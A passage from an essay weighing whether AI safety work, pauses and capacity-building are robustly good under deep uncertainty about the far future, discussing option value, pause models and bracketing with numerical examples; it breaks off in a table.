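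*Cluelessness* answers that the difference is one of degree. People understand how food affects the body, and they have eaten many sandwiches safely. They understand much less about the mechanisms by which their acts affect the whole future, and they have much less of a record of success in similar cases. The argument requires only that the coarseness be great enough for arbitrary details to change the verdict when total effects are judged, so it doesn't need a sharp boundary between the two kinds of decision.

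AI safety work falls somewhere between these cases. Researchers can test whether a monitoring system catches a misbehaving model, and they understand some of the reasons it does. But they have no experience with superintelligent AI. Targeting events in the next decade doesn't remove the difficulty if AI compresses a century of technological change into those years. Predicting such a decade in detail might be like predicting the twentieth century from 1900.

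Gregory Lewis, like Shulman in Jane's case, appeals to forecasting. Lewis argues that if people guess better than chance on difficult political questions, they should also guess better than chance about which acts do more good. DiGiovanni doubts that this skill carries over to the far future, and points out that a guess can reflect something other than the truth, such as biases in which hypotheses come to mind.

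The *AMA* took Ngo's point further. DiGiovanni suspected that people would still be clueless about building up the AI safety movement even if researchers had a good theory of movements that try to influence transformative technologies, and so knew which past cases to compare with AI safety. Such a theory would have to capture so many factors. But he mostly attributed cluelessness to people not having developed such theories yet, rather than to anything inherent in acting for the long term. He also guessed that people are slowly becoming less clueless, since rapid progress in AI lets them see more of the mechanisms that will shape the far future.

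*The Train to Arbitraryland* asks where along this range a person should stop trusting their judgement. It describes a train journey in which each station is a choice harder to assess than the last. At the first, a person can refuse to press a button that would certainly cause human extinction. At later stations, they can stop a superintelligent AI system, and then a group of bioengineers, from trying to kill everyone. Further along, the choices become political, such as persuading the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously. General community building for AI safety comes near the end.

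The essay presents a series of choices as stations on a train line. The choice at the first station is easy for anyone who thinks extinction is bad. The second raises a small doubt, because humanity might survive the attack and become better prepared for the next one. The essay compares preventing such an attack to suppressing small forest fires, which can make later fires worse. The doubt grows at each station as the threat becomes less likely to succeed and there are more side effects to consider. One passenger gets off before the train reaches any realistic choice, but can't say exactly where the border is.

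The essay shows that it is possible to judge total consequences if the situation is simple enough. A commenter objected that the first button is easy only because its description includes its long-run effects, and that a real button merely labelled "guaranteed catastrophe" would be much harder to assess. This is true, so the early stations can't establish that any real safety project is good, though they do establish that the empirical premise needs case-by-case support. A narrow test for a known flaw in an AI model may belong several stations before community building, even though people call both AI safety work.

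### Does more thought make reversals rarer?

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, proposes a way to measure how likely a verdict is to change. On this view, people are often unaware of a consideration because they haven't worked out the implications of facts they already know. For instance, they may know that commercial success funds AI research and that safer products sell better, but not have combined these facts into an objection to safety work. Further thought uncovers such implications, and West expects people to find the most important ones early.

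Let v be a person's current estimate of how much better one act is than another. The person can't predict whether further thought will raise or lower it, because if they could, they should have changed the estimate already. Let R be the total squared movement that they expect from further thought. A standard result in probability theory, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the chance that the final estimate will have the opposite sign:

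P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

If later considerations tend to matter less, R shrinks as the person keeps thinking. For example, if each new consideration moves the estimate half as far as the one before, and the last one moved it by m, the expected squared movement still to come is m²/3.

| Current estimate | Size of the last change | Remaining movement (R) | Greatest chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
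| 3 | 8 | 21.3 | 70% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 13% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 4% |

Chess programs use a similar idea. Stockfish, the leading one, searches for longer if its preferred move has changed often or recently, and plays once the choice has been stable for a while. A history of reversals is therefore a reason to think for longer, but it needn't prevent a decision forever.

One commenter pointed out that chess programs owe much of their success to experience with huge numbers of games, and that nobody has such experience with the far future. West accepted that estimates of R deserve some scepticism outside chess, though the inequality holds everywhere. West also conceded that R need not become small. If people kept finding considerations that completely changed their view, no amount of thought would make the verdict secure.

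The model is useful for AI safety because it makes a vague fear of surprises partly measurable. A group could record its estimate of a project's value after each round of criticism and see whether the changes were getting smaller. But small changes might only mean that the group had run out of ideas. West's limit applies to what people would conclude from the information they have and their own view of what matters, not to facts they have yet to discover or considerations they miss because of how they think.

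West's method also needs a single starting estimate. Suppose v runs from −1 to 3 across a representor, and R is 0.25 on every function. The chance of a reversal is then less than 3% where v is 3 and at most 20% where v is −1, so further thought would probably leave the estimate in favour of the project on some functions and against it on others. West expects precise probabilities to seem more natural once people have dealt with unawareness, but someone who already found them arbitrary could accept the whole model and still be unable to compare the acts.

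### Which premise matters most for AI safety work?

The competition didn't settle the dispute. *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026) reports 76 entries and a panel of Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself. The panelists saw some promise in the winning essays but said that their minds had not significantly changed.

DiGiovanni expects the most productive criticism to target the normative premise and the rejection of best guesses, because few people have examined either closely. Rejecting the normative premise could let people set some effects aside, and accepting best guesses would let them act on an estimate of all the effects together. Either change would affect how people should make almost any altruistic decision.

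For AI safety work, the empirical premise matters most. A person can accept the other two premises and still judge a safety project robustly positive if they understand its effects well enough. The empirical premise also differs most between projects. Evidence that a monitoring method has little commercial value, or that several independent bodies will control it, narrows the range of K without anyone having to solve a problem in decision theory.

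For broad efforts such as movement building or a campaign for a pause, the premise is convincing even without the catch-all. Known effects on the speed of AI, political power and international rivalry already make K positive on some functions and negative on others. Unimagined effects make the comparison harder still.

The catch-all matters most for a narrow project whose known effects are good on every function, including its effect on who ends up controlling the future. DiGiovanni's case is weaker here, because biased sampling gives a reason to doubt that unknown effects cancel out but doesn't show that they are large enough to outweigh a definite gain. If K is never below 2, the critic has to explain why a reasonable representor should include functions on which U is −2 or worse. The defender has to explain why it shouldn't, which is hard to do with confidence given the long history of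 changed verdicts.

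## Do delay and keeping options open avoid the problem?

People who can't tell whether an act will do good or harm often put off the decision until they know more. Humanity could take the same approach to AI by trying to survive so that wiser people can judge the far future, by stopping AI development until the important considerations are clear, or by building up the knowledge, money and influence to act well later. These strategies also affect the far future, so, like any other safety work, they have to be shown to be robustly positive.

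### Letting successors decide

The option value argument is meant for people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good. If humans survive, their descendants can learn more and then decide whether civilisation should continue or spread into space, whereas extinction is irreversible. Survival therefore looks like the safer choice even to someone who leans towards pessimism.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that the option exists but think it is worth fairly little. To make a well-reasoned decision not to settle space, successors would need sound values, a good understanding of what settlement would be like, and the will to act on moral grounds against strong economic incentives. They would also have to coordinate well enough to stop every group from leaving, since a single group could start settlement.

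Successors with all these qualities would probably have settled space fairly well anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI systems, that would not want to stop. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of this objection. In one, Lukas Gloor writes that leaving ethics to later generations ensures that people act on suffering-focused views "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". Gloor expects most future suffering to come from accidents that pass a point of no return, not from choices people make after years of reflection.

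A small example shows how much the objection matters. Suppose the future has an even chance of being good, worth 100, or bad, worth −140 if nobody stops it. Extinction is worth 0. If stopping is impossible, survival is worth 50 − 70 = −20. Now let q be the probability that successors are both wise and in control in a future that is heading for the bad outcome. If they are, they stop it, and it is worth 0 instead of −140. The option to stop is then worth 70q, and survival is worth

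−20 + 70q

This is positive when q is above about 29%. In every row below, successors are wise and in control in half of all futures.

| Wise and in control in good futures | Wise and in control in bad futures (q) | Value of the option | Value of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 35 | +15 |
| 70% | 30% | 21 | +1 |
| 90% | 10% | 7 | −13 |

The overall chance of wise successors doesn't determine whether survival is better than extinction, because the option has value only in bad futures, and only if successors there are both wise and in control. If successors in a bad future have a 20% chance of being wise, and wise ones have a 50% chance of being in control, the probability of both, q, is only 10%. Someone whose representor includes values of q from 10% to 50% can't say whether survival is better than extinction.

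Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the point with a case where it is uncertain whether a suffering-focused view or a more balanced one is correct, and whether indifferent or good agents will control the future. If the suffering-focused view is correct, settlement is worth −100 under indifferent agents and −10 under good ones. If the balanced view is correct, it is worth −5 under indifferent agents and 100 under good ones. The option to stop only changes the −10 to 0. If all four cases are equally likely, the average rises from −3.75 to −1.25, which is still negative.

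In a fuller model, the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, and the option is worth 0.07. For comparison, if those values followed a bell curve centred on zero, successors who stopped every bad future would add about 0.22.

The option is worth more to people whose doubts are mainly about ethics. If they trust future agents to be altruistic, they can expect those agents to work out the right view and act on it, but the option is worth nothing to someone whose main worry is that future agents won't be altruistic at all. Gloor also grants that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, partly because later discoveries could change people's views about which risks are worst.

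The option value argument also assumes that humanity can be trusted with the decision. One commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* feared that even reflective humans might accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous happiness, or endorse harsh retribution. The commenter compared such humans to paperclip maximisers that think long and hard about whether the paperclips should be green or blue. Another pointed out that survival also keeps open the possibility that humanity loses control and ends up with the worst kind of future.

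Some defenders say they value survival because it preserves people's ability to solve problems, whatever happens to total welfare. This avoids the welfare calculation, but it also gives up the impartial standard. Someone who cares about everyone's welfare still has to believe people will use that ability well.

Preventing an AI takeover also preserves people's chance to correct their mistakes, but the comparison is with an AI-run future rather than an empty universe. In the example, if the AI-run future were worth −20, any chance of wise successors would make human control better. If it were worth −10, that chance, q, would have to exceed about 14%.

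Option value therefore helps most with outcome robustness, because it gives people a reason to prefer the human future even if they don't know how good it will be. It doesn't help with implementation robustness, since it doesn't show that a given project prevents a takeover. It also still requires a judgement about sign, namely that successors would stop enough of the bad futures.

### Stopping AI development

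Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, partly agrees with DiGiovanni about unawareness, but thinks humanity clearly shouldn't attempt the transition to advanced AI now. In Dai's view, stopping AI development is the option least affected by unawareness, because it involves the least radical changes and is therefore the easiest to predict and steer. People could then search patiently for crucial considerations, and attempt the transition only when they seemed to have found the most important ones.

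This is a good argument about the near term, because a world that kept today's AI models and built no stronger ones would be much easier to understand than one with superintelligent systems. But robustness depends on how a pause differs from the default, and if the default is rapid AI progress, a pause changes a great deal. Dai's plan also ends in a transition to advanced AI, so its long-run value depends on whether a later transition would go better than an early one, which we can't infer from how familiar the years in between would be.

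No individual can choose a worldwide pause. People can campaign for one, but the campaign might instead produce a short pause or a pause in only one country.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a long halt. It argues that governments should set conservative limits and stop before anyone trains AI systems with dangerous capabilities, because nobody can reliably predict when those capabilities will develop. A pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

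*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that all sides observe. Its estimates of the probability of a global catastrophe depend on how long the takeoff would last at full speed:

| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 80% | 87% |
| Mutual pause of 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Mutual pause of 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

These benefits are very large, but a pause makes AI safer only if people use the time well. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a laboratory that devotes all its computing power to safety research halves the monthly danger from a given model every 2.9 months. After a year, the model would be about 17 times less dangerous. If safety research were a tenth as productive, a year of it would reduce the danger by only a quarter. Models already in use would also remain dangerous, because a pause removes only the extra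 danger of training stronger ones.

Progress may be faster after a pause in AI development, because computing power may keep growing during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a year's pause, a laboratory would therefore work twice as fast as before. A takeoff that would have lasted 18 months would then take about 11, so the pause would postpone its end by only about five months.

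Rules for restarting could prevent this. With four times the computing power, the laboratory could follow its original timetable by devoting an eighth of its capacity to capability research instead of half, leaving the rest for safety work or serving customers. Without such rules, a pause might gain time at the beginning, when AI systems are weaker, but lose some of it at the end, when they are most dangerous.

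Delay may let less careful developers build advanced AI first. Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) uses rough numbers to suggest that a careful company may be wrong to stop alone if it has an 80% chance of building advanced AI safely at speed and its rivals have a 60% chance.

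Whether a pause helps depends on what the company gains by waiting and how likely a rival is to finish first. Suppose the chance of a good result is 80% if the company continues and 90% if it pauses and still finishes first, but only 60% if a rival does. If pausing lets the rival finish first with probability k, the overall chance of a good result is 0.9 − 0.3k, which is better than 80% only if k is below one third. Someone whose range for k includes values above and below a third can't tell whether the pause helps.

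An agreement that binds everyone reduces this danger, but it may get harder to maintain. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but less than six after both sides had complied for two years. Inspectors would therefore have less and less time to detect cheating. If the leader pauses alone, the best time to do so is immediately if the takeoff would last 18 months, but about 15 months into the takeoff if it would last 36, and nobody knows which length is closer to the truth.

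Delaying superintelligence leaves people exposed to other risks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and other technologies may threaten civilisation before AI that could help protect it is built. If people who survived the launch of superintelligence could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40, launching it immediately would raise average remaining life expectancy even if the chance of it killing everyone were just under 97%.

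That calculation counts only people alive today and compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety progress, the best delay is often a few years. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good".

Someone who also counts future generations has more reason to wait, provided they expect the future to be good. Suppose one more year of safety research would reduce the chance that advanced AI causes extinction from 20% to 18%. Waiting is then worthwhile unless the chance of extinction from other causes during that year is more than about 2.4%.

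### What six weeks bought

A pause can gain much less time than its announced length. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the initial stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no specific incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

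Anthropic put off one training run by six weeks while other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an AI Futures Project estimate that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

The same forecasters expect more from waiting periods, during which a company can't use a new model to help develop the next one. They compared two versions, assuming that the period applies throughout the takeoff:

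| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A delay of two or three days is unlikely to change the overall risk much in either direction. Any sizeable benefit from Anthropic's delay would have to come from something else, such as better protection against theft of the model or the example it sets for other companies. A sceptical commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have used its computing power for later stages of their development anyway. If so, the company gave up little by delaying, and the delay is weak evidence of its willingness to stop.

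Lifland favours a much longer slowdown. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would have to reach an agreement. It recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, it recommends that the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing. This plan addresses the danger of losing to a rival, but it depends on the United States recognising in time that talks have failed.

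A verified worldwide pause does best on implementation robustness. It would almost certainly delay advanced AI, and there is a good chance that safety researchers would use the time productively. The case is weaker for a campaign or a pause by one company, because rivals could respond in ways that make it counterproductive. Outcome robustness still depends on whether a human future would be better than an AI-run one.

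### Research, savings and influence

People who don't trust any current project could prepare to choose better ones later. DiGiovanni calls this capacity-building and divides it into high-footprint and low-footprint strategies. High-footprint strategies visibly change the world, and include building a movement, spreading values, gaining influence over AI development and trying to make civilisation wiser. Low-footprint strategies include saving money, forming selective connections with influential people who share one's priorities, and doing research but sharing it only selectively.

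The case for high-footprint work is that the future should go better if more of its powerful agents have good values. DiGiovanni objects that "power for good values" is too broad a target. It covers access to advanced AI, influence over governments, the ability to attract supporters, bargaining strength and protection from catastrophe, and increasing one of these may reduce another. For example, helping the United States win an AI race might give liberal democratic values more power but also make misaligned AI more likely. Movement building also carries an attention hazard.

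These objections are strong because they describe effects that the AI safety movement may already have had. High-footprint work does better on outcome robustness than on implementation robustness. Many people would consider it good if such work reliably put wise and compassionate people in charge, though they might disagree about who qualifies. It is much less clear whether a particular campaign has that effect.

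Low-footprint work is harder to criticise, because learning more seems harmless. Suppose a safety project is equally likely to do good worth 10 or harm worth 12. Going ahead is worth −1 on average, so someone who has to choose now should do nothing. If a free study would reveal which effect the project has, they could go ahead only in the good case, for an expected value of 5. Free information never lowers expected value for someone who has precise probabilities and will use what they learn to maximise expected value, provided that gathering it has no other effects.

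DiGiovanni disputes that last condition. Someone who saves money for future opportunities may inspire others to save as well, leaving a project without money it needed immediately. Someone who spends an evening studying interventions instead of ethics may become more interested in intervening, and end up trying something worse than they otherwise would have. DiGiovanni admits that these side effects can look like nitpicks, but he thinks this is because people focus too much on what they intend and picture their future selves as perfectly faithful to their present aims.

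Imprecise credences also weaken the guarantee about free information, because learning something can widen a person's range of probabilities, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, and you see neither result. Your probability that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 0.5. You then learn that the two coins landed the same way up. Your probability for the fair coin now equals your earlier probability that the other coin landed heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If you were ready to bet on the fair coin before, you may no longer know whether to accept the same bet.

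Even so, DiGiovanni's examples are less convincing when research has a good chance of finding an answer. If a private study is worth 5, as in the example above, its side effects would have to do more than 5 units of harm to outweigh that, which seems unlikely for a few weeks of reading. But if the study has only a 2% chance of revealing the project's effect, and otherwise teaches nothing, it is worth 0.1, and much smaller side effects could outweigh it. The case for research depends on how likely it is to resolve someone's cluelessness, and people can't estimate that confidently while they are unaware of important considerations.

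Low-footprint work does best on implementation robustness, because a person who studies or saves will usually end up with more knowledge or money and affect few other people along the way. This is good overall only if they then use those resources well and in time. DiGiovanni argues that better-informed successors may be unable to repair all the harm done in the meantime, because some of it may become irreversible before anyone knows how to repair it. Timing is especially difficult for AI safety, since a plan to save for ten years will do little to prevent an AI takeover in year eight.

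## What follows if effects of unknown sign are set aside?

Saving, studying and waiting only postpone a judgement about the far future, whereas bracketing is a proposal for deciding without one. Suppose a donation certainly helps a child, but nobody can tell whether it makes the far future better or worse. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the donor can decide on the basis of the help to the child. DiGiovanni, a leading critic of the case for AI safety work, is one of the paper's four authors, though bracketing might provide a way to defend that case.

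Bracketing sets people aside only when two options are incomparable for them, not because they are far away or not yet born. People alive today can be set aside for the same reason. Bracketing is a different account of what an altruist ought to choose, not a shortcut for estimating total value.

### Two ways to bracket

Kollin and colleagues describe two versions. Both need a list of beneficiaries, which for now can be individual people.

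- *Bottom-up bracketing* compares the options for each person separately and sets aside everyone for whom they are incomparable. It then adds up the value for the people who remain and compares the totals on every function in the representor.
- *Top-down bracketing* compares the options for groups. It finds every group whose combined welfare allows a comparison, and keeps those that are not part of a larger group of this kind. It ranks one option above another if that option is at least as good for every group it keeps and better for at least one.

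"Better" has a slightly looser meaning here than in the earlier definition of maximality. An option is better for someone if its expected value for them is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one.

Neither bottom-up nor top-down bracketing can always rank two options. Suppose one option helps Ann only if it rains, another helps Ben by the same amount only if it stays dry, and the probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 1. The first option is better for Ann and the second is better for Ben, but either could have the higher expected total welfare, depending on the probability of rain. Bottom-up bracketing counts both people together, so it can't rank the options. Top-down bracketing produces two groups of one person each, and the options rank differently for each group.

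### The choice between two charities

Kollin and colleagues illustrate bracketing with Mogensen's choice between bed nets and treats for sick children. In their version, the value for future generations is −100 if natural resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 after a donation to Make-A-Wish, which pays for the treats. After a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for the nets, it is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, because saving lives may affect population and resource use.

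| Beneficiary | Against Malaria Foundation | Make-A-Wish |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Sick child | 0 | 1 |
| Future generations | −70 to 5 | 5 |
| Total | −60 to 15 | 6 |

The total for the nets can be higher or lower than 6, so the donations are incomparable and maximality permits either. Bracketing is meant to set future generations aside and compare only the effects on the two children, which favors the nets by 10 to 1.

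The published numbers don't quite produce this result. For future generations, the nets are as good as Make-A-Wish at a probability of 0.3 and worse at every higher probability. Make-A-Wish is therefore better for future generations by Kollin and colleagues' definition, so that group has to stay in the comparison, and neither version of bracketing gives a verdict. The example works if the lower probability is 0.2 instead of 0.3. The nets' value for future generations then ranges from −70 to 20, which extends both below and above Make-A-Wish's 5, and the nets' total value ranges from −60 to 30.

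Kollin and colleagues say the specific numbers are largely unimportant, and the slip is easy to fix. But it illustrates a limit of bracketing, which removes effects only when their direction is unknown. If a safety project would certainly harm some future people, a person can't ignore that harm just because nobody can estimate its size.

### Two cases of AI safety work

Suppose an AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and a safety programme affects them only by changing the risk of that catastrophe. Nobody can tell whether the human future the programme protects would be better than the AI-run future it prevents. If the far future is treated as a single beneficiary, the programme's effect on it could be equivalent to anything from losing a trillion lives to saving a trillion.

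| | Change in near-term risk | Expected present lives saved | Maximality | Bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Falls by 0.001 to 0.002 | 8 million to 16 million | Incomparable with the default | Favours the programme |
| Case 2 | Anything from a rise of 0.001 to a fall of 0.002 | −8 million to 16 million | Incomparable with the default | No verdict |

In case 1, the programme gives everyone alive a better chance of survival on every probability function. Both versions of bracketing set the far future aside and favour the programme. In case 2, the programme might raise or lower each person's chance of survival, so bracketing leaves no one on whom to base a decision.

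Bracketing can therefore remove doubts about the far future (outcome robustness), but not doubts about whether the work lowers the risk (implementation robustness). If a safety programme speeds up AI or makes companies complacent, it threatens present people too.

AI safety work that fails the second condition can even fare worse under bracketing than under maximality. Suppose a donor in case 2 can give a few thousand dollars either to the programme or to bed nets. A donation to the programme would change anyone's risk from AI by far less than a net changes a child's risk from malaria, so the nets are clearly better for the children who would receive them. The two gifts are incomparable for everyone else. Maximality permits either gift, whereas bracketing favours the nets.

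### From cluelessness to the near term

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing supports a focus on near-term effects. If credences about the far future are imprecise enough, its huge stakes make it indeterminate which option is best, and longtermism no longer provides guidance on what to do. But people can usually tell which option is better for at least some beneficiaries in the near future, so under bracketing they should choose based on those effects.

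Kollin and colleagues consider the reply that lock-ins make part of the far future predictable. They answer that people who know which lock-ins would be good still need to know which acts make those lock-ins more likely. They use the philosopher Friederich's examples of efforts that could backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and pandemic-prevention research on new pathogens could help somebody build a bioweapon.

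Unawareness makes the problem worse. Some philosophers of science would give the catch-all no probability at all, not even an imprecise one. Kollin and colleagues think that goes too far, but they take this view as support for large representors. They therefore think Greaves and MacAskill are unjustifiably confident about which functions a reasonable representor could contain.

These are stronger reasons for doubting far-future estimates than for turning away from AI risk. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would kill people now alive, so if Friederich's examples leave the direction of an effect uncertain, the effect on present people may be uncertain too. The argument also relies on a contrast between a near future that people understand and a far future that they don't. AI safety work doesn't clearly belong to either, because the catastrophe it aims to prevent could happen within a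 few years.

### Is AI safety work a near-term cause?

When Clifton summarised the theory online, a commenter objected that it needn't favour bed nets over AI safety. The commenter argued that most people who worry about the far future also think AI has a fairly high chance of killing many recipients of bed nets soon, so setting aside only the far future isn't enough to conclude that nets are better.

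The commenter referred to an earlier essay, *EA and Longtermism*, on how to recruit people to this work. ClaireZabel (2023) argued there that people don't need a theory about distant generations to care about a plausible, near-term danger, since "you and your loved ones might literally die". At the time she led a team at the foundation Open Philanthropy that supported the growth of the longtermist community.

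Economic arguments support the same conclusion. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. They think a democratic government couldn't use the longtermist argument, because acting on it would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

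*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) quantifies the near-term case. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over two decades, that value could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

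Jones adds that the answer depends on how effective the spending is. A reply to the commenter likewise argued that, even if AI would plausibly kill the recipients of bed nets, supporters of a specific project have to show that it lowers that risk in expectation and that it helps the beneficiaries who remain in the comparison more than the alternatives would. The reply was sceptical about the first requirement, because a project's effect seems sensitive to unfamiliar dynamics about which there is little evidence.

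The second requirement is harder to meet than it was when future generations counted. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, and spending $1 billion on safety work removes 1% of that risk, or one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, that saves 80,000 present lives in expectation, while the same money spent on nets saves about 250,000. If the risk is 5% and safety work still removes 1% of it, safety work saves 4 million. On the same assumption, it overtakes nets at a risk of about 0.3%. Someone whose range for the risk runs from 0.1% to 5% therefore can't say which does more for people alive today, even if they are sure that safety work helps.

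#### Pauses and present people

A pause is harder to defend on near-term grounds than safety work that doesn't slow AI down, because superintelligence might have saved people who die during the delay. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.8 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it causes.

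The best delay also depends on how fast safety research advances. In Bostrom's model, the longest delays are best when progress is moderate, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. Age matters too, since an elderly person may lose from a delay that benefits a 20-year-old. Someone who doubts that AI will soon extend lives can ignore most of these losses, but someone whose representor includes both that doubt and the opposite view may find the near-term effect of a pause indeterminate. Bracketing would then support some technical safety work without supporting a pause.

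#### Animals alive in the near future

The two cases above counted only humans, but an impartial standard also counts animals. If farmed animals have bad lives and human survival keeps farms running, lowering the near-term risk is better for present people and worse for animals farmed in the next few decades. In Clifton's similar example, eating less meat spares farmed animals but may increase the number of wild animals with bad lives. If nobody can weigh the groups against each other, top-down bracketing keeps some groups for which the change is better and some for which it is worse, so it gives no verdict. Setting aside the far future therefore doesn't guarantee an answer about bed nets, diets or AI.

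### Does an incomparable effect provide no reason?

Bracketing conflicts with the usual understanding of incomparability. Incomparable options aren't tied, so adding a small bonus to one shouldn't settle the choice between them. In case 1, the possible loss of a trillion lives makes the options incomparable, but bracketing sets that possibility aside and settles the choice on the basis of 8 million lives.

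The philosopher Hedden raises this objection against Super-Strong Pareto, a principle that bottom-up bracketing satisfies. The principle ranks one option above another if the first is better for somebody and the second is better for nobody. Hedden argues that when the options are incomparable for one person, the reasons that concern that person do not cancel out, so a benefit to somebody else need not determine which option ranks higher. Kollin and colleagues reply that this argument assumes a view of reasons they reject. On their bottom-up version of bracketing, a person for whom the options are incomparable provides no reason for or against either.

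Their reply shows that Hedden's argument isn't decisive, but they accept that it doesn't show their own view is right. Their case rests mainly on the sensible verdicts that bracketing gives in examples like the two charities. Someone who isn't already inclined to ignore the nets' long-run effects has less reason to be persuaded by these examples.

DiGiovanni himself has doubted that a verdict reached by bracketing is as urgent as an ordinary one, because he still cares about the effects it sets aside. In *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), Impartial Partially responds with a case where the probabilities are known. Suppose an act saves a life and also has a 50% chance of doing enormous good and a 50% chance of doing equally enormous harm. The long-run effects cancel in expectation, although one of them will happen. Few people would conclude that saving the life is less urgent, and Impartial Partially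 asks why it should be less urgent when the probabilities are unknown.

DiGiovanni granted that individuals for whom the options are incomparable might give no reason to choose either option. He still thought that a bracketed verdict had less weight in an overall decision than a verdict based on the expected value of all effects. On this view, the 8 million lives in case 1 favour the programme, but less strongly than they would if the far future were known to be unaffected.

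### When the total is clear but individual effects aren't

The two versions of bracketing agree about the charities and both AI cases. They disagree when people can compare the total but not the effects on most individuals. In this example from Kollin and colleagues, the probability of state 1 could be anything from 0 to 1.

| | A in state 1 | A in state 2 | B in state 1 | B in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
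| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 20 | 20 |

Option A is better for person 1. For each of the other two people, the better option depends on the state, so bottom-up bracketing sets them aside and chooses A. Yet in every state, B produces a total of 20 and A only 11. Choosing A therefore violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better overall if its total value is higher in every state. Top-down bracketing can compare the totals for all three people, so it chooses B. A safety treaty could have this structure if it would certainly save many lives but nobody knew which of two countries it would protect and which it would endanger.

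Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. They considered a compromise that follows the total when it is determinate and uses bottom-up bracketing when it isn't. But if a fourth person's uncertain stakes are large enough to make the total indeterminate, the compromise again favors A, even though B is still clearly better for persons 2 and 3 taken together.

The top-down version produces an odd result of its own when we add a fourth person with the same stakes as person 1. It favours A for persons 1 and 2 considered alone and for persons 3 and 4 considered alone, but B for all four together. Kollin and colleagues accept this because persons 2 and 3 provide a strong reason for B only when they are in the same group.

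Impartial Partially's essay, a winner of the August 2026 competition on cluelessness, defends the bottom-up choice of A. It argues that if altruistic reasons come from individuals, we should ask which option gives each person better prospects before adding anything up. Person 1 could object to B, but neither of the others could object to A given the chooser's beliefs. Adding the other two people's welfare together creates a reason for B that neither of them provides alone. Similarly, DiGiovanni suggests that if a moral theory favours neither of two options, it gives no grounds for objecting to either.

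The essay supports this priority for individuals with a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which an infinite line of people has one person at each whole-number level of welfare, including negative levels. If everyone's welfare rises by 100, everyone is better off, but there is still one person at each level, so a list of welfare levels without names would not change. The case is good evidence that it matters who has which level of welfare. It is weaker evidence for choosing A, because everyone on the line gains for certain, whereas choosing A gives persons 2 and 3 together 10 units less in every state.

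One of the competition's judges also questioned whether B is better for nobody. If we call whoever would receive 20 under B "Twiggy", then choosing A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, although nobody knows whether Twiggy is person 2 or person 3. A defender has to explain why names like "person 2" pick out beneficiaries in the right way and "Twiggy" doesn't.

### Rankings that go in circles

Both versions of bracketing can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Kollin and colleagues give an example with two people in which the probability of each state is again completely unknown.

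| | Person 1 in either state | Person 2 in state 1 | Person 2 in state 2 |
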